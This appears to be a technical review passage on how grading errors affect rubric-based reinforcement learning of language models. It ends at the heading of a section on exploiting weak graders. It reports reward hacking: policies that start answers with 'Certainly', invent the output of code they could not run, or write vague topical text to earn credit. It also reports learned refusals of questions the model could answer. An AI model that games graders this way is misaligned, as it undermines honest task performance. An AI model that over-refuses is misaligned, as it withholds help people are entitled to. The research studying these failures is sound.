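The factor a − b, known as Youden's index, also determines the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with one yes-or-no verdict per rollout. In its model, the policy improves if a is greater than b, drifts if they are equal and gets worse if a is smaller. As long as a is greater, random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. The paper's experiments on programming tasks with inserted errors showed the same switch from improving to getting worse.

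Graders judge some criteria better than others. If a and b differ between criteria but not between rollouts, each criterion's weight is in effect multiplied by its own a − b. Suppose a rubric weights formatting and factual accuracy equally, and the grader's a − b is 0.9 for formatting and 0.3 for accuracy. The policy then trains as if the rubric weighted formatting three times as heavily as accuracy.

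Small random grading errors do little harm in practice. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5B policy trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.8 when the checker randomly rejected 10% of correct answers, and to 46.8 when it randomly accepted 10% of wrong ones. False positives may do more harm because wrong answers often outnumber correct ones. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, a 10% false-positive rate adds 0.7 undeserved rewards on average, while a 10% false-negative rate removes 0.1 deserved ones.

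Some models tolerate larger random errors better than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes runs in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. It also concludes that random errors can lower the final result, not just delay it, when the number of training steps is fixed.

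### Repeated calls and larger panels

Averaging several calls to the lenient grader would reduce its random error. If the errors were independent, about seven calls would match one call to the accurate grader. Even then, the accurate grader would be the better buy if it cost less than seven times as much per call.

The errors of repeated calls are rarely independent. If they have correlation ρ, the value of n calls in independent calls is

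n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Repeated calls to a grader are never worth more than 1/ρ independent calls, where ρ is the correlation between them, so if ρ is above 0.15, no number of repeats makes the lenient grader as accurate as the accurate one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured much higher correlations when graders chose the better of two answers. For Qwen3 models, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97, so even unlimited repeats are worth less than 1.1 independent calls. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

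Rubric verdicts can be just as consistent when grading is repeated. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 510 criteria five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of them. Averaging the five verdicts on each criterion would have changed almost none of the results, whether they were right or wrong.

Using different models helps more, but they also share errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with decision models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten graders, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. By the formula above, a panel with that correlation would be equivalent to at most 4.8 independent graders, whatever its size.

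Sampling more rollouts per prompt doesn't reliably average out grading errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight rollouts would average out errors only about as well as 1.7 rollouts with independent errors. Some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

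### Errors that depend on how the answer is written

The group mean removes b only if b is the same for every rollout. Suppose the lenient grader's false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when a rollout mentions a criterion's topic without meeting the criterion. The worse rollout in the example meets four criteria and mentions the topics of the other four, so its expected score is 4 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.60 = 6.0 criteria. The better rollout meets five and doesn't mention the topics of the other three, so it has an expected score of only 5 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.30 = 5.4.

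With one call per criterion, the better rollout now ranks first with probability about 0.35. Averaging seven independent calls lowers this to 0.15, because it reduces the random error but not the bias. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help either, since it gives the policy more examples of the habit that the biased grader rewards.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two types of error directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and inserted errors into the checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. The results were very different when the checker accepted every answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies:

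| Checker | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

In the "Certainly" case, the policy opened its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every answer earned full reward, the reward signal no longer pushed it to improve. In the "python" case, the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

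Two properties of a trigger largely explained the outcome: how often the untrained policy already produced it, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Among triggers that went with poor answers, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones died out because the correct part of the reward favored answers without them.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct number on either side. In another, it accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse policy, probably because the reward pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

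False negatives did less damage in these tests because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

### Credit for missing content

Rubric graders also make errors of this kind without anyone inserting them. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

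Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and once with GPT-5.4-mini. A reference panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to separate test prompts and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs the training reward rose while the panel's scores fell.

To test what the graders were rewarding, GPT-5.5 was used to make two edited versions of each of 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit for a criterion during training. One edit deleted everything that satisfied the criterion but kept the general statements around it. The control edit deleted general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the grader still gave credit after each edit, counting only criteria it had credited in the intact answer.

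| Training grader | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini gave credit only 11 percentage points less often when the text the criterion asked for was removed than when unrelated text was removed. If those two rates were its b and a on every criterion, it would rank the better of the two example rollouts first with probability 0.53, barely above chance. Its ordinary false-positive rate is probably lower, because the test used only criteria that had already earned credit and left in the on-topic wording that tends to earn it. But a policy can learn to write answers like the edited ones, which keep that wording and omit what the criterion asks for.

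A single such error can reverse the direction of an answer's update. In the group of four bicarbonate answers from the first section, the third computes the full deficit and stops, and its advantage is −0.35. If it added a vague remark about careful dosing and the grader accepted this as an explanation of partial correction, its reward would rise from 0.37 to 0.63 and its advantage to +0.18. The advantage of the second answer, which does explain partial correction, would fall from +0.35 to +0.18 as well.

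In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the grader gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their full method also rewrites unclear criteria, adjusts weights and adds a reward for answers from which a small model can recover the key facts. Qwen3-4B trained with the full method reached 78.4% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, compared with 72.4% with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, but each configuration was trained only once, so a difference that small could be chance.

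### Ties and saturation

Errors can also remove differences in reward between rollouts. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, scoring the whole rubric in one call to a 3B grader left up to a third of groups with the same reward for every rollout, so the policy could learn nothing from those groups.

A single criterion likewise doesn't affect how rollouts are ranked when they all get the same verdict on it. In a medical training run with Qwen3-4B, described in *RuACT* (2026), no rollout met the criterion in 25% of cases and every rollout met it in 36%, so 61% of the verdicts had no effect on the ranking.

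A lenient grader makes this worse. Suppose four of eight rollouts meet a criterion, and the grader always gives them credit but also accepts each of the other four with probability 0.8. The chance that all eight get credit is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and when that happens, a criterion that should have split the group in half contributes nothing. The false-positive rate can rise as the policy learns what the grader accepts. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximate answers, the rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50 and learning stalled.

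Rollouts that receive the same verdict on a criterion often still differ in how well they meet it. In *RuACT*, a separate grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the scores varied on 71% of the criteria that every rollout had met. The method therefore splits such criteria into narrower ones and keeps those that distinguish between the current rollouts. For Qwen3-4B, this step alone raised the average over four test sets from 56.5% to 57.3%, but it required more grading.

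Breaking ties helps only if the new differences reflect quality. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests adding imaginary rollouts with zero reward to groups in which every real rollout succeeded. This gives all the real rollouts a positive advantage but doesn't distinguish between them. Qwen3-4B averaged between 32.9 and 36.6 over eight benchmarks with this method, compared with 38.7 with ordinary GRPO.

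Random grading errors also break ties without adding information about quality. If eight rollouts are equally good and the grader wrongly marks one criterion as unmet in one of them, the update penalizes that rollout as if it were worse. A low tie rate therefore doesn't prove that a grader is good.

### Errors that carry over to new prompts

The errors discussed so far affect prompts that the policy trains on. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which grading errors also change the policy's answers to new questions. In 814 GRPO runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The task has one verdict per answer and no rubric, so individual errors are easy to trace.

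The graders were mostly log-probability graders with 8 to 13 billion parameters. At the usual cutoff of 0.5 they accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter cutoffs, including one at which each grader accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that Llama answered correctly. At the strict cutoff, the Qwen3.5-9B grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Llama was then tested on 187 other capitals of former states, which it had named correctly before training and which did not appear in the training questions. After training, it replied "I don't know" for 98% of them, but still named nearly all present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

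They confirmed the cause by copying another grader's verdicts and changing only those 12. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were rejected. With a less strict set of verdicts, refusals rose from 5% to 90%. Egashira and colleagues' policies could avoid false negatives by changing the form of their answers. Here the false negatives depended on the kind of question, so refusing was the safer way to earn reward.

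Other errors stayed with the questions on which they occurred. Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Grader error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other graders reject | 9% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

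The policy can learn grading errors tied to answer length or question type because it can recognize those features in any prompt or answer, whereas arbitrary errors have no pattern to learn. By this reasoning, the effect of rewarding topical wording under a rubric should also carry over to new prompts, though Yue and Vance did not test open-ended answers.

The trained policies learned hardly any of the grader's factual knowledge. Policies trained with the answer key or a much stronger grader corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a policy trained on the majority vote of its own earlier answers.

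Using a panel of graders did not stop the models from losing the former capitals. Yue and Vance combined five graders by majority vote, with the same overall strictness, and the panel still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. After training, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 95%. The problem wasn't visible in overall accuracy or the share of refusals, because policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused to give about as many known answers, spread across all kinds of question.

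## Training runs that differ only in the grader

The most direct way to test whether a cheaper grader lowers the trained model's quality is to train the same policy several times on the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the grader. Four studies have done this with graders of very different sizes and prices. Swapping the grader changed the policy's score by 11 points in one study and made almost no difference in another.

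### Four sets of runs

The earliest comparison is in an appendix to *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy with each of four graders. Every grader read the whole rubric and returned one rating.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders that judged one criterion per call. Its training method, RuscaRL, puts some of the criteria into the policy's prompt early in training and gradually removes them. Every run used the same procedure, so the comparison between graders is still fair.

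*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote open-ended instructions as specific scenarios, generated detailed rubrics for them and compared three graders. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared five graders that each gave one rating for the whole rubric, and added GPT-4o as a sixth to compare costs.

| Study | Policy | Training prompts | Steps | Evaluation grader |
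|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Medical questions | 300 | GPT-4o-mini (also a training grader) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4,500 HealthBench conversations | about 350 | GPT-4.1 |
| *QUBRIC* | Qwen2.5-32B, already fine-tuned | 8,000 rewritten instructions | 60 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (also a training grader) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | RaR-Medicine | 100 | GPT-4o-mini (also a training grader), then GLM-5.3-Flash |

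The next table gives the trained policies' scores in percent. For Gunjal and colleagues, the first test is a medical one. For Zhou and colleagues, the first test is 500 held-out HealthBench conversations and the second is LLMEval-Med, a clinical benchmark. For *QUBRIC*, the first is the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, and the second is PLawBench, a benchmark of Chinese legal reasoning. For Liu and colleagues, the first is the English part of HealthBench and the second is the same answers regraded by GLM-5.3-Flash. Prices are the API charges for grading the 6,400 rollouts of one run.

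| Study | Training grader | Size or price | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen-7B-Instruct | 7B | 26.7 | |
| | Qwen-14B-Instruct | 14B | 25.0 | |
| | Qwen-32B-Instruct | 32B | 26.2 | |
| | GPT-4o-mini | size undisclosed | 27.9 | |
| Zhou and colleagues | None (untrained policy) | | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 30B (3B active) | 48.9 | 60.9 |
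| | Qwen3-32B | 32B | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 120B (5B active) | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 235B (22B active) | 56.6 | 65.8 |
| *QUBRIC* | None (starting policy) | | 68.6 | 37.1 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 32B | 71.9 | 42.8 |
| | Qwen3-235B | 235B (22B active) | 71.2 | 41.3 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | size undisclosed | 70.4 | 41.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | None (untrained policy) | | 25.7 | |
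| | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | size undisclosed | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 235B (22B active) | 30.9 | 29.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 120B (5B active) | 32.2 | |
| | GPT-4o | $18.42 | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | $3.47 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | $0.99 | 33.9 | 30.8 |

The evaluation graders are a weakness in three of the four studies. When the same model grades both training and evaluation, the policy can gain points by learning that model's preferences. GPT-4o-mini did both in two studies, and Fan and Yoon's test in the previous section showed how lenient it can be. Only Zhou and colleagues evaluated throughout with a grader that they had not used in training.

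None of the studies reports repeated training runs for the scores in the table. Zhou and colleagues average scores over three runs, but the untrained policy's scores vary about as much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.3) as those of the policy trained with Qwen3-32B (0.4). This suggests that they trained once with each grader and evaluated each policy three times.

### Size, price and agreement with experts

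Zhou and colleagues also tested their graders on 940 criteria that human experts had judged. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the graders agreed with the experts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 |
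| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 |

The 7B grader agreed least with the experts and produced the worst policy, but that policy still improved two thirds as much as the one trained with the largest grader. Graders with higher expert agreement than Qwen3-32B did not produce clearly better policies.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed equally well with the experts, yet the policies trained with them ended 7.7 points apart, so kappa doesn't explain this gap in the middle of the table. With 940 criteria, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is too large to distinguish a grader at 0.74 from one at 0.76. A check like this can identify a poor grader, but it isn't precise enough to choose between two decent ones.

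The policy trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the grader scored 7.5 points lower than the one trained with Qwen3-32B, which Zhou and colleagues call "only a slight degradation". The difference is nearly a quarter of what the policy gained from training with the 32B grader. Switching graders cut grading time from 60 to 18 s per step, which would shorten a step from 115 to 73 s. Zhou and colleagues estimate that overlapping grading with sampling would shorten the step to 75 s with the original grader, saving nearly as much time without changing the grader's verdicts.

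In the runs by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained the best policies, ahead of Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking followed neither size nor price. GPT-4o-mini's result was partly due to its also being the evaluation grader. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the same answers, DeepSeek's policy lost 0.7 points, GPT-4o-mini's lost 3.1 and GPT-4o's lost 5.1. DeepSeek then led the single graders by more than 2 points. GPT-4o, which cost $18.42 per run, had trained a policy no better than the one from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The policies trained with OpenAI's graders had apparently learned something that raises scores from GPT-4o-mini but not from GLM.

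The ranking of graders also changed with the subject. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on science questions, training five policies per grader and testing them on half of GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no evaluation grader. DeepSeek, a strong grader in medicine, came last with 34.5%, while GPT-4o-mini reached 40.0% and the best single grader 40.6%. But half of GPQA-Diamond is 99 questions, so the whole range is about six questions. They also tested one policy per grader on all 198 questions, with the answer choices in ten different orders. Those scores ranged only from 36.1% to 38.4%, and DeepSeek was close to the top.

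Two comparisons from earlier sections also show that a grader's size is an unreliable guide to the quality of the trained model. Xie and colleagues trained a better policy with a 1.7B probe than with an 8B generative grader. In the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, a 20B grader beat a 3B one by only about a point on average.

### How answer length changes the ranking

In *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader scored 32.2 on the English part of HealthBench but only 20.8 on a subset of 1,000 prompts, well below the untrained policy. The gap is mainly due to the limit on answer length, which was 8,192 tokens in the full test and 1,024 tokens (about 4,000 characters) in the subset.

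| Training grader | Answers that reached the short limit | Score with short limit | Score with long limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 16.3% | 31.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 29.6 | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | 31.7 | 33.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 20.8 | 32.2 |

Nearly every answer from the GPT-OSS policy was cut off partway, and the policy earned nothing for whatever it would have written next. The limit also changed the other graders' rankings. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite ranks second of the four with the short limit and last with the long one, so a team choosing between it and GPT-4o-mini could pick either, depending on a setting unrelated to grading.

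Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's policy hit the limit in three quarters of its answers and still scored best. Perhaps the GPT-OSS policy put its useful content later in its answers. Training also used the 1,024-token limit, so toward the end of training GPT-OSS-120B was probably giving many unfinished answers higher scores than shorter, complete ones.

A length penalty can fix some of this without a new grader. When Liu and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the grader and added such a penalty, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the score with the short limit rose from 29.6 to 31.4. In *QUBRIC*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rewarded longer answers, and the policy trained with it hit the token limit more often. That may be why this policy scored no higher than the others, even though Sonnet was also the evaluation grader.

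### Precise rubrics and small graders

A small grader should need less knowledge if the criterion states what to look for. Gunjal and colleagues tested this first on fixed answers. They took about 3,000 medical answers that clinicians had approved, had OpenAI's o3 write a worse version of each, and counted how often a grader rated the original higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for graders of every size, and helped small graders the most. Scale AI, which ran the study, presented this as a way to make training cheaper.

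The training runs support that idea less firmly. Without rubrics, the policies trained with the 7B, 14B and 32B graders and GPT-4o-mini scored 22.0, 24.9, 25.4 and 25.3, respectively. With rubrics, they scored 26.7, 25.0, 26.2 and 27.9. The gap between the 7B grader and GPT-4o-mini narrowed from 3.3 points to 1.2, and the range over all four graders fell from 3.4 points to 2.9. But that narrowing comes entirely from the 7B grader, and the range among the other three grew from 0.5 points to 2.9. One lucky or unlucky run could explain either pattern.

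*QUBRIC* compares graders using rubrics whose criteria mostly state what a response should say, so the grader doesn't have to work out what is accurate. For example, it prefers "the response explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" to a criterion that asks for a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands. The policy trained with the 32B grader was the best on two of the three tests. On the third, ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, it scored 38.5, compared with 39.5 for the policy trained with the 235B grader, 37.6 for the one trained with Sonnet and 34.4 before training.

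On 100 verdicts that people checked in *QUBRIC*, Qwen3-235B was lenient, with 16 false positives and 1 false negative, while Sonnet 4.6 was strict, with 1 false positive and 18 false negatives. The two graders trained similar policies, which fits the algebra of the previous section, where leniency that applies equally to every rollout cancels out. However, the sample is small, and the annotators could see the graders' verdicts before giving their own.

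In their survey, Shan and Shao cite *EvoLM* for the suggestion that smaller graders "may require more precise rubrics", while larger ones can manage with coarser criteria. In *EvoLM*, one 8B model writes the rubrics and also answers the prompts, while a frozen 1.7B model does the grading. To train the rubric writer, the system takes pairs of answers in which one is presumed better and computes

rubric reward = 0.7 × (grader's score for the better answer − its score for the other) + 0.3 × format check

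The rubric writer therefore learns to produce criteria that this particular grader can use. It replaces "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with criteria that state the expected result, such as 144, which a 1.7B model can check for in an answer. If the rubric writer gets the number wrong, the grader will reward the wrong answer.

After 500 training steps, the policy in *EvoLM* averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Most of those benchmarks have checkable answers, so the evaluation is reasonably independent. The same 1.7B model graded both runs, so the 2.6-point difference comes from the rubrics. *EvoLM* also varies the size of the grader, but this changes the rubrics too, because the rubric writer's reward depends on the grader. The evidence shows that a 1.7B grader can be good enough when the rubrics suit it, but not that a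 small grader is better than a large one.

### Two graders in place of one

Liu and colleagues also developed RaRE, a method that trains with two graders at once. Both graders rate each rollout from 1 to 5. The software reads p(k), the probability that a grader assigns to each rating k, and computes

E = Σₖ k × p(k)

V = Σₖ (k − E)² × p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + V)

E is the expected rating and V is its variance. The confidence c is 1 when the grader is certain of its rating and falls as the probabilities spread out. The reward is the confidence-weighted average of the two graders' expected ratings, divided by the top rating:

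r = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

Suppose the first grader is certain of a 4 and the second is split evenly between 2 and 4. The expected ratings are 4 and 3, the variances 0 and 1, and the confidences 1 and 0.5. The reward is 5.5/7.5 = 0.73, whereas a plain average would give 0.70.

RaRE then drops rollouts on which the graders disagree too much:

d = |E₁ − E₂| / 4

In the medical runs, the threshold for d was 0.30, a gap of 1.2 rating points. When d is above the threshold, RaRE replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the remaining rollouts in the group. The rollout's advantage is then zero, so it has no direct effect on the update. In the example, d is 0.25, so RaRE doesn't replace the reward.

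One disagreement concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override the refusal, but the policy's answer was that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. In four runs with this pair of graders, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the rollouts that the filter dropped, so the filter mostly removes answers that the more lenient grader overrated.

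| Graders | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single grader | | 33.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 30.7 |
| | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 33.0 |
| | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 29.5 |
| | Confidence weighting, disagreements dropped (RaRE) | 36.4 |

RaRE still scored higher than DeepSeek alone when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers, by 35.5 to 33.2. RaRE doubles the number of grader calls per run from 6,400 to 12,800, but the second grader is cheap. The bill was $4.46, less than a quarter of the cost of GPT-4o. The median wait for a batch of rewards rose from 1.01 to 2.06 s because the software called the graders one after the other. Calling them in parallel would avoid most of this increase.

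The gain in science was not statistically significant. RaRE reached 41.2% on GPQA-Diamond over five training runs, and the best single grader reached 40.6%, a difference of less than one question in 99.

The medical result also calls for caution because luck in individual training runs may have affected the scores. With Gemini and DeepSeek on the 1,000-prompt subset, plain averaging scored 31.4. Dropping 2% of rollouts lowered this to 27.3, dropping 5% raised it to 33.0, and dropping 9% gave 30.1. It's hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score by 4 points when dropping 5% raises it, so luck is a more plausible cause. Luck of that size would be about as large as the 4.3-point range across the five single graders. Liu and colleagues checked their chosen threshold for RaRE on prompts they hadn't used to choose it, where the score was 36.2. This guards against a lucky choice of prompts,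 but a lucky training run could still have raised the score.

### What a finding of "no difference" can show

Suppose that repeated training runs with the same grader vary with a standard deviation of s points. The difference between two single runs then has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s

In the repeated runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, s ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 points. On the hard prompts in *QUBRIC*, the policy trained with the 32B grader scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained with the 235B grader. If s is about 1 point, the true difference could be anywhere from 3.5 points in favor of the smaller grader to 2.1 points against it. Training with the 235B grader added only 2.6 points, so the smaller grader might still lose most of that benefit.

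The plateau that Zhou and colleagues found is better evidence, because training had a much larger effect. The policy trained with Qwen3-32B as the grader scored 0.2 points below the one trained with the 235B grader. With the same margin, using the smaller grader lowers the score by at most about 3 points, out of a gain of 33.

More runs would narrow the margin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, a team needs about

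n = 15.7 × (s/δ)²

runs per grader, which is 16 runs for a difference of one point and 4 for a difference of two, if s is 1. A team that wants to show that a cheap grader is good enough should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept and then check that the margin of error excludes anything larger.

Even a precise finding of no difference between graders may reflect a limit elsewhere in the setup. Liu and colleagues repeated three of their runs with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Under full training, the models graded by GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and the filtered Gemini–DeepSeek pair had scored 29.6, 31.7 and 33.0 on the 1,000-prompt subset. With LoRA all three scored 29.5, so someone who had run only that version would have concluded that the grader doesn't matter.

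Short runs can hide a difference as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into graders. Policies took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting six of them and never exploited the other two. Runs lasted 60 steps in *QUBRIC* and 100 in *Judging the Judges*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks policies under a weak and a strong grader, and the errors the weak grader rewards become more common as training goes on.

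## When the policy learns to exploit a weak grader

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score high only because the grader made a mistake. A grader's errors can therefore do more damage the longer a run lasts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured this in four long runs with two graders.

### A weak and a strong grader

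Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other, with all other settings the same. Each grader call covered the whole rubric and returned an explanation and a verdict for every criterion. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

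Before training, they compared several graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy:

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
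| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The error rates here are shares of all criteria, so they understate how often a grader accepts an unmet one. The untrained policy met roughly 30% of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% is about 15% of the unmet criteria wrongly accepted, and its 6.8% is about 23% of the met ones wrongly rejected. In the earlier notation for grading errors, a − b is about 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. Both values are far above zero, so if the errors affected all rollouts alike, GPT-4o-mini would slow learning without misdirecting it.

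The two graders' scores were even closer when measured against human experts' verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of about 80 in both medicine and science, similar to the panel's members, while GPT-4o-mini had 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Judging each criterion in a separate call changed these scores by less than 1.5 points on the medical answers.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training grader and the panel scored the answers. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training grader marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

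exploitation rate = Σ w × n × u / Σ w × n

The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. A criterion's weight is w, n is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and u is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the training grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. Criteria that split the panel don't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

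| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the new credit went to criteria that no panel member considered met. This share can rise because false credit becomes more common or because real improvement runs out. The second cause clearly contributed, since the panel's average reward for this policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

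HealthBench gives a more independent check, because its rubrics played no part in training and a different model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The medical policies scored as follows on 1,000 conversations:

| Step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

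The weak run peaked at step 200. The paper reports that it then lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from the scores in the table is 19%. The policy still finished 6 points above where it started, so training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader was much better than no training.

Larger policies also exploited the weak grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with that grader and 14B and 32B policies, the panel gave higher rewards, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They trained only once in each setting, so the exact size of the gap between graders remains uncertain. The rise itself is unlikely to be luck, because it appeared in two subjects and at three policy sizes.

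### What the grader credits by mistake

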